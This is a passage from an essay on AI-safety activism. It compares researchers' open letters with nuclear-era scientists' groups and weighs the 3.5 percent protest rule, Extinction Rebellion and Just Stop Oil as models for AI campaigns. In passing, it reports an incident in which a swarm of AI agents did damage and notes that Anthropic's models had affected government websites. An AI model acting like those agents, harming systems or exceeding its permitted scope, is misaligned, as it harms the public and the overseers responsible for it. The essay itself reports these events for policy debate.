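Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace of AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own progress, he argued, and a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like the ones in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

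In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

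David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs but companies with many small models could not. Critics on the left are similarly suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race it wanted to slow. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the lab's staff earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at the lab.

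The charge of self-interest fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits cost a small company proportionally more. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would mainly affect labs at the frontier, and the lab with the best model would lose the most research help. But a slowdown that binds everyone also makes it harder for a rival to overtake the leader. The November plan partly answers one of Karpf's objections, that monitoring fails unless a government can enforce it. Judging Amodei's character cannot settle the argument, so it is more useful to ask who would write the rules, who would pay for them, and whether a company could withdraw from them.

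Amodei's warnings have also irritated politicians. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found lawmakers of both parties tired of executives who promised prosperity and warned of doom in the same appearance. The Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". Administration officials were annoyed that Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic said that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. This irritation makes the next warning easier to ignore, although it does not resemble what happened to Oppenheimer.

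### Employees with shares

FAS's founders spoke out after the bomb had fallen on two cities, when everyone knew it worked and many of the scientists were leaving for universities. AI researchers are warning about systems that do not exist yet, while working for the companies that intend to build them. This gives them a chance to change the outcome, which the atomic scientists largely missed, but the public may wonder why people who fear the technology keep building it. Amodei answers that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian states might build it first. Szilard wanted an American bomb for much the same reason, and by the time Germany was out of the race, the project had enough momentum to continue without that reason.

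The atomic scientists also had interests of their own, such as research money and the freedom to publish, but none of them stood to get rich from the bomb. Many AI researchers own shares or options in their employers. Belfield cites a report from the late 2010s that even specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. A shareholder who calls for a slowdown may be speaking against their own interest, which makes them more believable, or they may be advertising how powerful the product is. Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made some departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after an outcry.

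AI researchers have bargaining power that Szilard lacked, because companies compete for a small number of skilled people. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the American military, and in June Google said that it would not renew the contract. *Pacing the Frontier* instead asked the government for help, and the signatories' bosses signed it too. Their support made the letter more newsworthy and safer for junior staff to sign, but the bosses would probably not have signed a text that asked anything painful of their companies. Some staff are less cautious, however. VandeHei and Allen report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

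This power may not last. Nolan notes that Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code by June 2026. If AI takes over research as well, a threat to resign will matter much less, so researchers who plan to make that threat should probably not wait.

### Which nuclear-era models are missing?

| Nuclear-era model | Nearest AI counterpart in 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| FAS: builders lobby legislators through their own organisation | Open letters from company staff | A lasting membership body independent of employers |
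| Pauling's petition: many scientists reassure the public that a fear is reasonable | The 2023 extinction statement | A specific demand |
| Pugwash: private contact between rival countries | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Many participants from the leading companies |
| Union of Concerned Scientists: outsiders check official claims | METR and Palisade Research | Guaranteed access to unreleased models |
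| PSR and IPPNW: a trusted profession describes the consequences | Occasional articles by doctors | An organisation of any size |

Scientists are already applying the Pugwash model to AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The US and Chinese governments also agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and AI came up again when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). Official talks do not replace private ones between scientists, because a diplomat who suggests an idea may commit a government to it.

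AI has no real equivalent of FAS. An organisation that researchers ran and funded themselves could lobby for policies their employers dislike and help members who lost their jobs for speaking out. Former employees might be the best people to start one, provided they have sold their shares or disclose that they still hold them.

The anti-nuclear doctors' groups have the weakest counterpart in AI activism, though such a group might be the easiest to create. In 2023, an article in BMJ Global Health by some IPPNW doctors called for a halt to self-improving AI, but no mass organisation followed. Members of other professions could also fill this role. For example, the engineers who run the electricity grid could describe what would happen to a city if AI agents cut off its power for a fortnight. Like the Boston doctors, they could do this without first settling how likely the disaster was, and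 few of them own shares in an AI lab.

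## Asking how many people are needed: Extinction Rebellion and the 3.5 percent rule

A few thousand atomic scientists could influence Congress because they understood the bomb better than its members did. Campaigners without rare expertise depend more on numbers, so they want to know how many people they need. Since 2013, many have taken the answer to be 3.5 percent of the population. Extinction Rebellion built its strategy around that figure and never came close to reaching it, but still got some of what it wanted.

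### Where the number comes from

In 2006 Erica Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, attended a workshop and read there that unarmed movements could do better than armed revolts. The examples were mostly famous successes, and Chenoweth wondered about failures such as Tiananmen Square. Another participant, the political scientist Maria Stephan, suggested that they test the claim. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. A campaign succeeded if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. These rules excluded the American civil rights movement and made India's independence struggle only a partial success, because the British took too long to leave.

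In their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth worked out the 3.5 percent figure later, while preparing for a workshop with activists, and announced it in a 2013 TEDx talk. Every campaign in the data that mobilised at least that share of the population had won.

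The share is the number of people at the campaign's peak event, usually its largest demonstration, divided by the population. According to Commons Library, Chenoweth did not add up everyone who took part during the campaign. Activists often get this wrong, partly because Chenoweth spoke of "sustained" participation in the talk. Tanner (2021), in *The rule of 3.5% has been broken*, corrected the mistake for an animal rights group that had treated the rule as dogma. Tanner's example was the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. Between 15 and 26 million Americans, roughly 5 to 8 percent of the population, joined them at some point that summer, but not all at once, so the total is not comparable with 3.5 percent.

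### How much the pattern proves

Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy* notes that the eleventh largest campaign in the data was the Palestinian uprising in 1990, which involved 3.45 percent of the population and is recorded as a failure. That implies that only about ten campaigns passed 3.5 percent. The threshold may be 3.5 rather than 3 or 4 because this large failure fell just below it. By these figures, the Palestinians turned out 150,000 people and needed 152,000 to reach the threshold, but nobody seriously thinks that another 2,000 would have ended the occupation.

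All ten campaigns of that size succeeded, but ten is a small sample. Even if such campaigns had a true success rate of 80 percent, all ten would succeed about one time in nine. Many of the participation figures are also rough estimates, especially the older ones, so a campaign close to the threshold could easily belong on the other side of it.

Even if every movement that reached 3.5 percent of the population had won, that would not show that the size of the crowd caused the victory. A movement that can bring out that many people probably has wide support, good organisers and a weakened opponent, any of which might explain why it wins. People may also join because the regime already looks likely to fall. A campaign that found a shortcut to the same turnout would have none of these advantages.

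Chenoweth makes a similar point in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). The figure describes past movements and does not tell future ones what to do. Most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached it, and some that passed it failed. A movement in Bahrain failed after 2011 even though more than 6 percent of the population had taken part at its peak, and one in Brunei failed in 1962 with about 4 percent. The original data covered 1962, so the rule already had an exception when Chenoweth announced it.

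Other failures may be missing too. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that violent campaigns are recorded whether they win or lose, while peaceful ones that fizzle out may leave little trace. He reran the book's main statistical models and simulated what would happen if some failures had been overlooked. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough to overturn the finding that nonviolence works better. This is a bigger problem for the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns than for the 3.5 percent rule, since a crowd that large is hard to overlook except in a very small country. In Brunei, 4 percent was only a few thousand people.

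The past may also be a poor guide to what a crowd can do now. Harvard Magazine reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time since 2010. Chenoweth thinks that governments have learned to keep their soldiers loyal and that movements rely too much on street protest alone. Organising online has also cut the time it takes to assemble 100,000 people from months to days, so a crowd that size is now weaker evidence that a movement can keep going.

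### Extinction Rebellion's plan

Extinction Rebellion grew out of Rising Up!, a small network of British activists formed in 2016, whose campaigns mostly went unnoticed. Carvalho and Gardner's *Extinction Rebellion* describes a strategy paper that one member, Roger Hallam, wrote in December 2017. Most campaigners believed that people stop listening if you tell them how bad climate change is. Hallam thought this might be true of most people, but that 1 to 5 percent would be frightened enough to act. He wanted Rising Up! to ask those people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison.

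Members then toured the country giving a public talk, at first mainly to existing activists. In October 2018 a column in The Guardian and a post by Bernie Sanders brought them a wider audience, and about 1,000 people gathered outside Parliament to hear a "Declaration of Rebellion". Police arrested 15 people for blocking a road. In April 2019 thousands of people occupied bridges and other sites in central London for two weeks, and the police made more than 1,000 arrests. Many of the protesters were fairly new to protesting, and nearly three quarters of those in London had previously been to ten demonstrations or fewer.

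The idea spread abroad quickly. Groups in at least 34 other countries protested during the same fortnight, and Carvalho and Gardner later counted more than 1,000 local chapters in over 80 countries. New chapters could adopt the name, the logo and three short demands: "Tell the Truth" (the emergency declaration), "Act Now" (the 2025 target) and "Decide Together" (the citizens' assembly). The American branch added a fourth demand, about racial and indigenous justice.

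The chapters also adopted the 3.5 percent rule, and it became less accurate as it spread. Matthews (2020) collected examples in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*. According to the American website, governments facing 3.5 percent of the population in sustained resistance "inevitably concede or collapse". A video from the New York chapter shortened this to "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". Speakers' notes for the public talk gave the figure as 1 to 3 percent, and Gail Bradbrook, another co-founder, told an interviewer that a movement needed between 1 and 3.4 percent.

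### Autocracies and democracies

Matthews belongs to Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand and wanted it to succeed, but he thinks it applied the research to the wrong kind of campaign. The data contain no nonviolent campaign from Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, and no campaign anywhere for an environmental law. Chenoweth had been open about this before Extinction Rebellion existed, saying in a 2016 radio interview that "we don't know yet" whether anti-war or anti-nuclear movements had similar success rates.

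The distinction matters because autocrats can fall when the police stop obeying them. When protesters filled Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on them, and some said later that they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Their disobedience helped force Slobodan Milošević from power. A British prime minister faces no such danger from a blocked bridge, because the police can clear it without shooting anyone. Ministers can adopt part of the demand, set up a review or invite the movement's leaders to join a committee. They can also point out that more than 96 percent of the population did not join the protests but can still vote.

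The rule has defenders. Extinction Rebellion did not want to overthrow anyone, and passing a law ought to take less force than removing a dictator. Carlyle (2019), in *XR*, an article for Peace News, accepts most of the limits of the data but is sure that two million Britons could "accomplish incredible things" if they refused to cooperate for nine to 18 months. But Carlyle doubts that blocking one road after another would ever attract that many people. This view is reasonable, but it relies on common sense rather than Chenoweth's data, so it gives no basis for a specific threshold.

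New Zealand came close to testing the rule. On 27 September 2019 an estimated 170,000 people, or 3.5 percent of the population, joined a climate strike. Greenpeace's New Zealand branch said this was "enough to change our world". Six weeks later Parliament passed a net-zero law almost unanimously. But the government had introduced the bill in May, and the law set a weaker target for methane from livestock, one of the country's biggest sources of emissions. The strike may have helped the bill pass, but it didn't produce the sudden surrender that the rule had led people to expect.

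Rupert Read, a spokesman for Extinction Rebellion, raised a different objection in a speech that December. He argued that the movements that reached 3.5 percent had been trying to win over their country, and that the size of the crowd was a by-product. Chenoweth has similarly warned that a movement that organises only to hit a number may end up as "a loud but wildly unpopular minority". Hallam's plan carried this risk from the beginning, because a group that needs only the most frightened few percent has little reason to care what everyone else thinks. In October 2019, a YouGov poll of 3,482 British adults found that 54 percent opposed Extinction Rebellion's disruption of roads and public transport and 36 percent supported it.

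Movements often copy a tactic before anyone has checked whether it works. Matthews gives the example of American students in the 1980s who built replica shantytowns on campus to press their colleges to sell investments linked to South Africa. The shantytowns got a lot of press, which students took as a sign that they worked, and the tactic spread quickly. But a later study found that colleges with shantytowns sold these investments more slowly than colleges without them, perhaps because students built more shantytowns at the colleges that most resisted selling.

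### What Extinction Rebellion achieved

Even a crowd of 20,000 in April 2019 would have been only 0.03 percent of the British population. Yet on 1 May, within a week of the end of the occupations, the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The net-zero law followed on 27 June. Parliamentary committees commissioned a citizens' assembly of 108 people, which met in 2020 to discuss how to reach net zero by 2050, not 2025. The government did not have to follow its advice. Extinction Rebellion therefore got a weakened version of each of its three demands within about a year.

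Extinction Rebellion deserves the most credit for the climate emergency declaration, which came soon after its protests and was its first demand. But the group did not invent the idea, as activists in Australia and the United States had been urging governments to make such declarations for years. It was also the easiest demand for MPs to grant, because the motion was not binding.

The case is weaker for the net-zero law, which is binding. The government had asked its official climate advisers about a net-zero target in mid-October 2018, two weeks before the Declaration of Rebellion. On 2 May 2019 they recommended a 2050 target, and Theresa May, who was about to leave office, had her own reasons to want a legacy. Some such law was probably coming, though the protests may well have made it quicker and less controversial, given that it took only eight weeks. Harrison's estimate that protest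 raised the chance of Britain's 2019 climate policies by 40 to 70 percentage points is believable for the declaration but looks too high for the law. The law was also harder to carry out than to pass, and in 2021 the same advisers found notable progress in only five of 34 sectors.

Public concern rose as well. In June 2019, 27 percent of people told YouGov that the environment was one of the three most important issues facing the country, a record at the time. Extinction Rebellion can't take all the credit for that either, because schoolchildren were also striking over the climate that spring, and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change during the April occupations. But the protests had made the subject hard to avoid. People can dislike a protest and still think more about its subject afterwards, which helps explain how concern could rise even though the tactic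 was unpopular.

### How far away 3.5 percent is

In Britain, 3.5 percent of the population is about 2.4 million people, and in the United States it is nearly 12 million. The table shows how much larger some well-known protests would have had to be to reach that share of their country's population at the time. The figure for Glasgow, where people marched during United Nations climate talks, comes from The Economist. "No Kings" was a day of protests across the United States against President Trump. It drew nearly 2 percent of the population, according to Convergence.

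| Protest | Turnout | Increase needed to reach 3.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand climate strike, September 2019 | 170,000 | None |
| "No Kings", June 2025 | Nearly 2 percent of Americans | Almost twofold |
| Nuclear freeze rally, New York, June 1982 | About 1 million | 8-fold |
| Glasgow climate march, November 2021 | 100,000 | 23-fold |
| Extinction Rebellion's first protest, October 2018 | About 1,000 | 2,300-fold |
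| London AI march, 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 by the higher count | 2,400-fold |
| London AI march, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at its peak | 8,000-fold |
| San Francisco AI march, March 2026 | Nearly 200 | 60,000-fold |

The protests' order in the table has little to do with their results. President Trump stayed in office after the "No Kings" protests, even though their target resembled those in Chenoweth's data. The freeze rally drew a much smaller share of the population but probably helped change Reagan's tone. AI activists may take some comfort from the size of London's November march, which by the higher count was about as large as Extinction Rebellion's first protest, held six months before Parliament declared a climate emergency. But Extinction Rebellion could draw on decades of climate campaigning and a scientific consensus.

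None of the main AI groups has clearly based its strategy on the rule. PauseAI UK's most ambitious scenario has a million people in Westminster, about 1.4 percent of the UK population. But people who helped to build Extinction Rebellion, such as Frieda Lurken, now campaign on AI, and they may use the rule there too. An AI group that cites it should expect journalists to ask about Bahrain, where an uprising failed even though more than 3.5 percent of the population took part.

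### What a policy campaign could count

If turnout rises from one protest to the next, people are probably hearing about the issue and finding the events worth attending. A large crowd also shows politicians that some voters care enough to attend. But turnout does not show how many other people agree with the protesters. Tanner notes that support for Black Lives Matter peaked at 67 percent in June 2020, so for every protester there were many more sympathisers at home. A campaign can find out whether it has such sympathisers only by polling people who do not come to its protests.

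Even that much support may not produce a law. Many American cities and states changed their policing rules after the 2020 protests, but Congress passed no major reform, because a bill that got through the House could not get through the Senate. For a campaign that wants legislation, the most important number is how many votes it lacks, which depends on who can block the bill.

Chenoweth's more recent research with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking supports the same conclusion. They found that movements could win with very few participants if they concentrated on the members of the elite most likely to switch sides, because one defection can set off others. The movements they studied wanted to defeat governments, so this finding needs the same caution as the 3.5 percent rule. Still, it suggests more practical questions than how to fill Westminster. If an AI bill is 20 votes short, campaigners need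 to know which MPs might change their minds and how many of each MP's constituents would be willing to go and see them.

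## Deciding how disruptive to be: Just Stop Oil

A campaign that can't draw a big crowd can still get on the news by disrupting something. Roger Hallam and other veterans of Extinction Rebellion built two groups around that idea, Insulate Britain in 2021 and Just Stop Oil in 2022. Neither needed many people, as long as some would risk prison. AI groups are also small, and Just Stop Oil is a useful case for them because researchers polled the public before and after its protests.

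### From oil depots to a Van Gogh

Insulate Britain wanted the government to pay for insulating all social housing by 2025 and to plan the same for every home by 2030. From September 2021 its members sat down on the M25, the motorway around London. The authorities obtained injunctions against them, and in November a court jailed nine members for breaking one.

Just Stop Oil had a simpler demand, that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Ministers could meet it just by not issuing licences, whereas insulating millions of homes takes money and builders.

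At first, Just Stop Oil targeted the oil industry directly. Waging Nonviolence (2023), which draws on interviews with 12 members, describes how the group occupied depots and blocked trucks. The target made sense, but the press was busy covering Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022, Google searches for the group peaked at only 3 percent of Extinction Rebellion's record.

Then in October two members threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* at the National Gallery in London. Glass protected the painting, and a video of the protest got almost 50 million views on Twitter. The group later climbed gantries over the M25 and interrupted Wimbledon, an Ashes cricket match and the BBC Proms.

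Disruption was very effective at getting Just Stop Oil attention. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) counted mentions in British newspapers over three years and found that the group got considerably more than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a legal protest that drew 30,000 people, according to Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?*, but Just Stop Oil's far smaller actions got more newspaper coverage that month.

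Much less of the message got through. Only about 14 percent of the articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles about the group stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did, even though the paper sometimes sympathised with the group. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed a sample of 250 people in July 2023, which was not nationally representative, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. The name can't have helped, since it sounds like a demand to stop using oil at once.

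### Did Just Stop Oil win?

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its street protests because the government had met its demand. Labour had won the 2024 election on a promise to issue no new oil and gas licences, and it kept the policy in office.

The claim is only partly true. The group's original demand also covered consents, which companies need to develop fields they already have licences for. Labour's promise did not cover existing licences, and a government plan of November 2025 allowed some new drilling next to existing fields. Rosebank, a North Sea project with about 500 million barrels, won approval in September 2023, after 18 months of protests.

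It is harder to tell whether Labour would have adopted the policy without Just Stop Oil. Keir Starmer, then Labour's leader, had opposed the proposed Cambo oilfield in 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed. That same year, the International Energy Agency said that a world on course for net zero would need no new oil and gas fields. Larger environmental groups were making the same argument. When Labour confirmed its policy in June 2023, the association with Just Stop Oil, the policy's most famous supporter, was an embarrassment. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and Starmer called the group "pathetic". Labour stuck to the policy despite this association, so it probably had other reasons for wanting it.

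Berglund and colleagues think nobody can say whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests, but they credit Just Stop Oil with making oil and gas licences a bigger issue. Newspaper articles mentioning the licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of the group. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government announced on 31 July that it would grant hundreds of new licences, which would have led to many articles in August even without the protests.

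Just Stop Oil may deserve credit for starting a national argument about licences, but the extra attention did not immediately help its cause either. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By the end of July, 42 percent told YouGov that it was right to issue new licences and 27 percent that it was wrong. Most of the shift was among Conservative voters, so Berglund and colleagues attribute it to the government's arguments about energy security rather than to the protests. By February 2025 supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents again.

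### What the experiments found

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people read about left-wing and right-wing movements that used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. In all six, people supported a movement less when its tactics were extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. They thought the extreme actions immoral, felt less connection with the protesters and stopped identifying with them. The dilemma is that the same actions can also win attention and put pressure on institutions.

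A disruptive group may still help its more moderate allies. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first used either peaceful or radical tactics, and the second was a moderate group whose description never changed. In the climate experiment, the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

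The moderates benefited from the comparison. Their average support was 73.2 out of 100 among people who had just read about radical tactics and 69.3 among the others, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Reading about a radical aim, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, made no difference.

This is a small gain for the moderates, and the radicals lost more than the moderates gained. In the other experiment, on animal rights, the moderates' score rose from 5.01 to 5.25 while the radicals' fell from 3.94 to 2.99. Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about two groups in quick succession makes the contrast sharper than it would be in real life, and that opponents might persuade the public that the two groups are the same.

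The largest experiment found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested a representative sample of 8,001 French people, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Support for a moderate group did not rise.

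Other recent experiments found that disruption made protesters less popular without reducing support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint put people off the activists but not off climate action. In an American experiment, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, civil disobedience made the activists less popular than a legal march did, but it had no effect on support for their demand to end new oil and gas drilling, which is close to Just Stop Oil's own demand.

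### What happened around real protests

Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to survey about 2,000 people three times around the depot blockades of April 2022. Its *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports that 56 percent opposed the protests and 18 percent supported them. But support for Just Stop Oil's goals hardly changed, going from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. Given the margin of error, any fall would have been tiny. The share of people who said they were willing to take some kind of climate action rose from 8.7 to 11.3 percent, though this could easily have been chance.

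In November 2022, Just Stop Oil told researchers that it was about to disrupt the M25 for a week. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people beforehand and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Ostarek and colleagues published a paper on these data in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Campaigners often quote a bigger rise, from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, as the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) does. Social Change Lab reported that rise as support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, not for the organisation. The Climate Emergency Fund funds disruptive groups, so it has an interest in the larger number.

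The United Nations climate talks in Egypt opened the day before the M25 protests and were also in the news, so they could explain the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. The researchers reply that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies in general. If the talks were responsible, one would expect support for those policies to have grown too. This is a good answer, but it supports only a small effect. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by about 0.2 points. On those figures, awareness of Just Stop Oil explains about a third of the rise in average support, which was itself small, from 4.35 to 4.41.

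The November survey also found weak signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who did not. Average support can stay the same while two groups move in opposite directions.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Method | Support for the disruptive group | Support for the cause | Support for moderates |
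|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Six experiments | Fell | Fell in five of six | Not tested |
| Simpson and colleagues | Two experiments | Fell | No change | Rose slightly |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | One large experiment | Fell | Fell | No change |
| Social Change Lab, April 2022 | Three polls around real protests | Low | No change | Not tested |
| Social Change Lab, November 2022 | Same people before and after real protests | Not measured | Rose, probably because of the climate talks | Rose slightly |

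The studies mostly agree that disruptive protesters make themselves unpopular. They disagree about how the protests affect their cause and moderate groups. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a German study from 2026, notes in its introduction that much of this disagreement comes from differences in method.

An experiment can isolate the effect of a protest because researchers randomly assign who reads about it. But participants read one description, usually of a group they have never heard of, and answer questions minutes later. By November 2022 almost everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, and most had made up their minds about climate change years before, so one more protest was unlikely to change many of their views. Polls measure opinion among people who already have this background, but they cannot show what those people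 would have thought without the protests.

Sample size also matters, because an experiment on 511 people can miss a small loss of support that one on 8,001 would detect. The French result should therefore count for more than any single small study that found no harm to the cause, though France may differ from Britain.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns long-term effects. Social Change Lab's surveys covered a few weeks, which is too short to rule out a slow backlash. Berglund and colleagues found that concern about climate change stayed high in polls from 2021 to 2025, with 82 percent calling it an important issue in 2023, even though only 16 percent had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. Three years of irritation with the group evidently did not turn the British against climate action. It may have turned them against protesters in general, but Berglund and colleagues consider that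 question unsettled.

Campaigners can reasonably expect a disruptive protest to make their group somewhat less popular but do little or no harm to support for the cause. It may also help moderate groups, but too little to plan around. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, on a University of Hamburg blog, recommends checking regularly whether a tactic still has public support or has started to provoke a negative reaction. It also suggests that radical and moderate groups should stress the same grievances, so that attention to one group helps the other somewhat.

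### New laws and long sentences

The protests also led to tougher laws. The Public Order Act 2023 created offences such as "locking on" (attaching oneself to something or someone) and interfering with national infrastructure such as major roads, which can mean a year in prison. It also let courts ban individuals from protesting. Ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify the crackdown, and according to police statistics the new powers were used mainly against its members.

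The longest sentences came under an earlier law, from 2022, which set a maximum of ten years for causing a public nuisance. In July 2024 a judge gave Hallam five years and four other activists four years each for planning the M25 protests of November 2022, partly on a Zoom call. These were among the longest sentences for peaceful protest in modern British history, and they were for the same week of protests that gave Social Change Lab its evidence of a benefit to moderates.

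Sixteen activists appealed, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal shortened six of the sentences. It cut Hallam's to four years and those of the other M25 planners to three years or 30 months. It left the two soup-throwers' terms at two years and 20 months. Less than three weeks after the ruling, Just Stop Oil announced the end of its protests. It said it was stopping because it had won, but it relied on people willing to go to prison, and the sentences must have made them harder to recruit.

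Public sympathy for non-violent protesters did not protect Just Stop Oil. In a 2023 survey, only 29 percent of people chose prison as the right punishment for a non-violent protest such as blocking a road. A year later, when YouGov asked about the Just Stop Oil sentences, a majority approved. The M25 protests were more disruptive than a typical road block, which may explain some of the difference, but the group's unpopularity probably explains some too.

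The court cases have also outlasted the campaign. In September 2026 a court in Oxford gave suspended sentences to two supporters who had sprayed a university building orange almost three years earlier, according to Just Stop Oil (2026). *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists* (Montague, 2026) reports on a study, co-published by the campaign group Defend Our Juries, that counted 286 cases of climate and Palestine protesters in British prisons since 2019. In the 256 cases with reliable records, jail time totalled 136 years, or about six months each.

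Berglund and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame the protesters for their own repression. That may be right, but anyone planning a campaign still has to consider the repression it could provoke, which also affects other movements. An AI group that blocks a British road today risks penalties that Extinction Rebellion did not face in 2019.

### Blockades at AI companies

AI activists have mostly stayed within the law, which PauseAI requires of its members. The main exception is Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and chained the doors shut. Morgan (2026) reported in the online magazine UnHerd that two people were awaiting trial over protests there in February 2025. Stop AI hoped to use the trial to present the danger of extinction to a jury. In November 2025, an investigator walked on stage at a public event to serve OpenAI's chief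 executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena. Just Stop Oil's trials also made news, though they rarely helped the defendants.

The blockades have remained small. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. A person can believe that the danger is extreme and still doubt that blocking a door would reduce it, so the gap is not necessarily hypocrisy, though critics may call it that.

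Blocking an office door does not stop a model from running, so a blockade at an AI company does little except attract attention. That attention may matter more for AI than it did for the climate. Social Change Lab suspected that British concern about climate change was already so high that protests had little room to raise it. Fewer people have firm views about AI, so a protest could move more of them, in either direction. The name "Stop AI" could easily cause the same confusion as "Just Stop Oil", because the group wants to ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, not every chatbot. A group could cheaply check whether the public understands its demand by repeating Berglund and colleagues' test and asking people after a protest what the protesters wanted.

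The evidence on moderate allies applies poorly to AI activism. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, so people could tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. Most people have never heard of PauseAI, and they may not distinguish it from Stop AI. Social Change Lab itself thinks the benefit to moderates may depend on a large movement with clear differences between its groups.

### Hunger strikes

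A hunger strike puts pressure on a company without blocking anyone's way. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had by then left the group, fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for about a week. He told Transformer that protesters put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying", not by holding a one-day protest. Both men got press coverage, but neither company responded.

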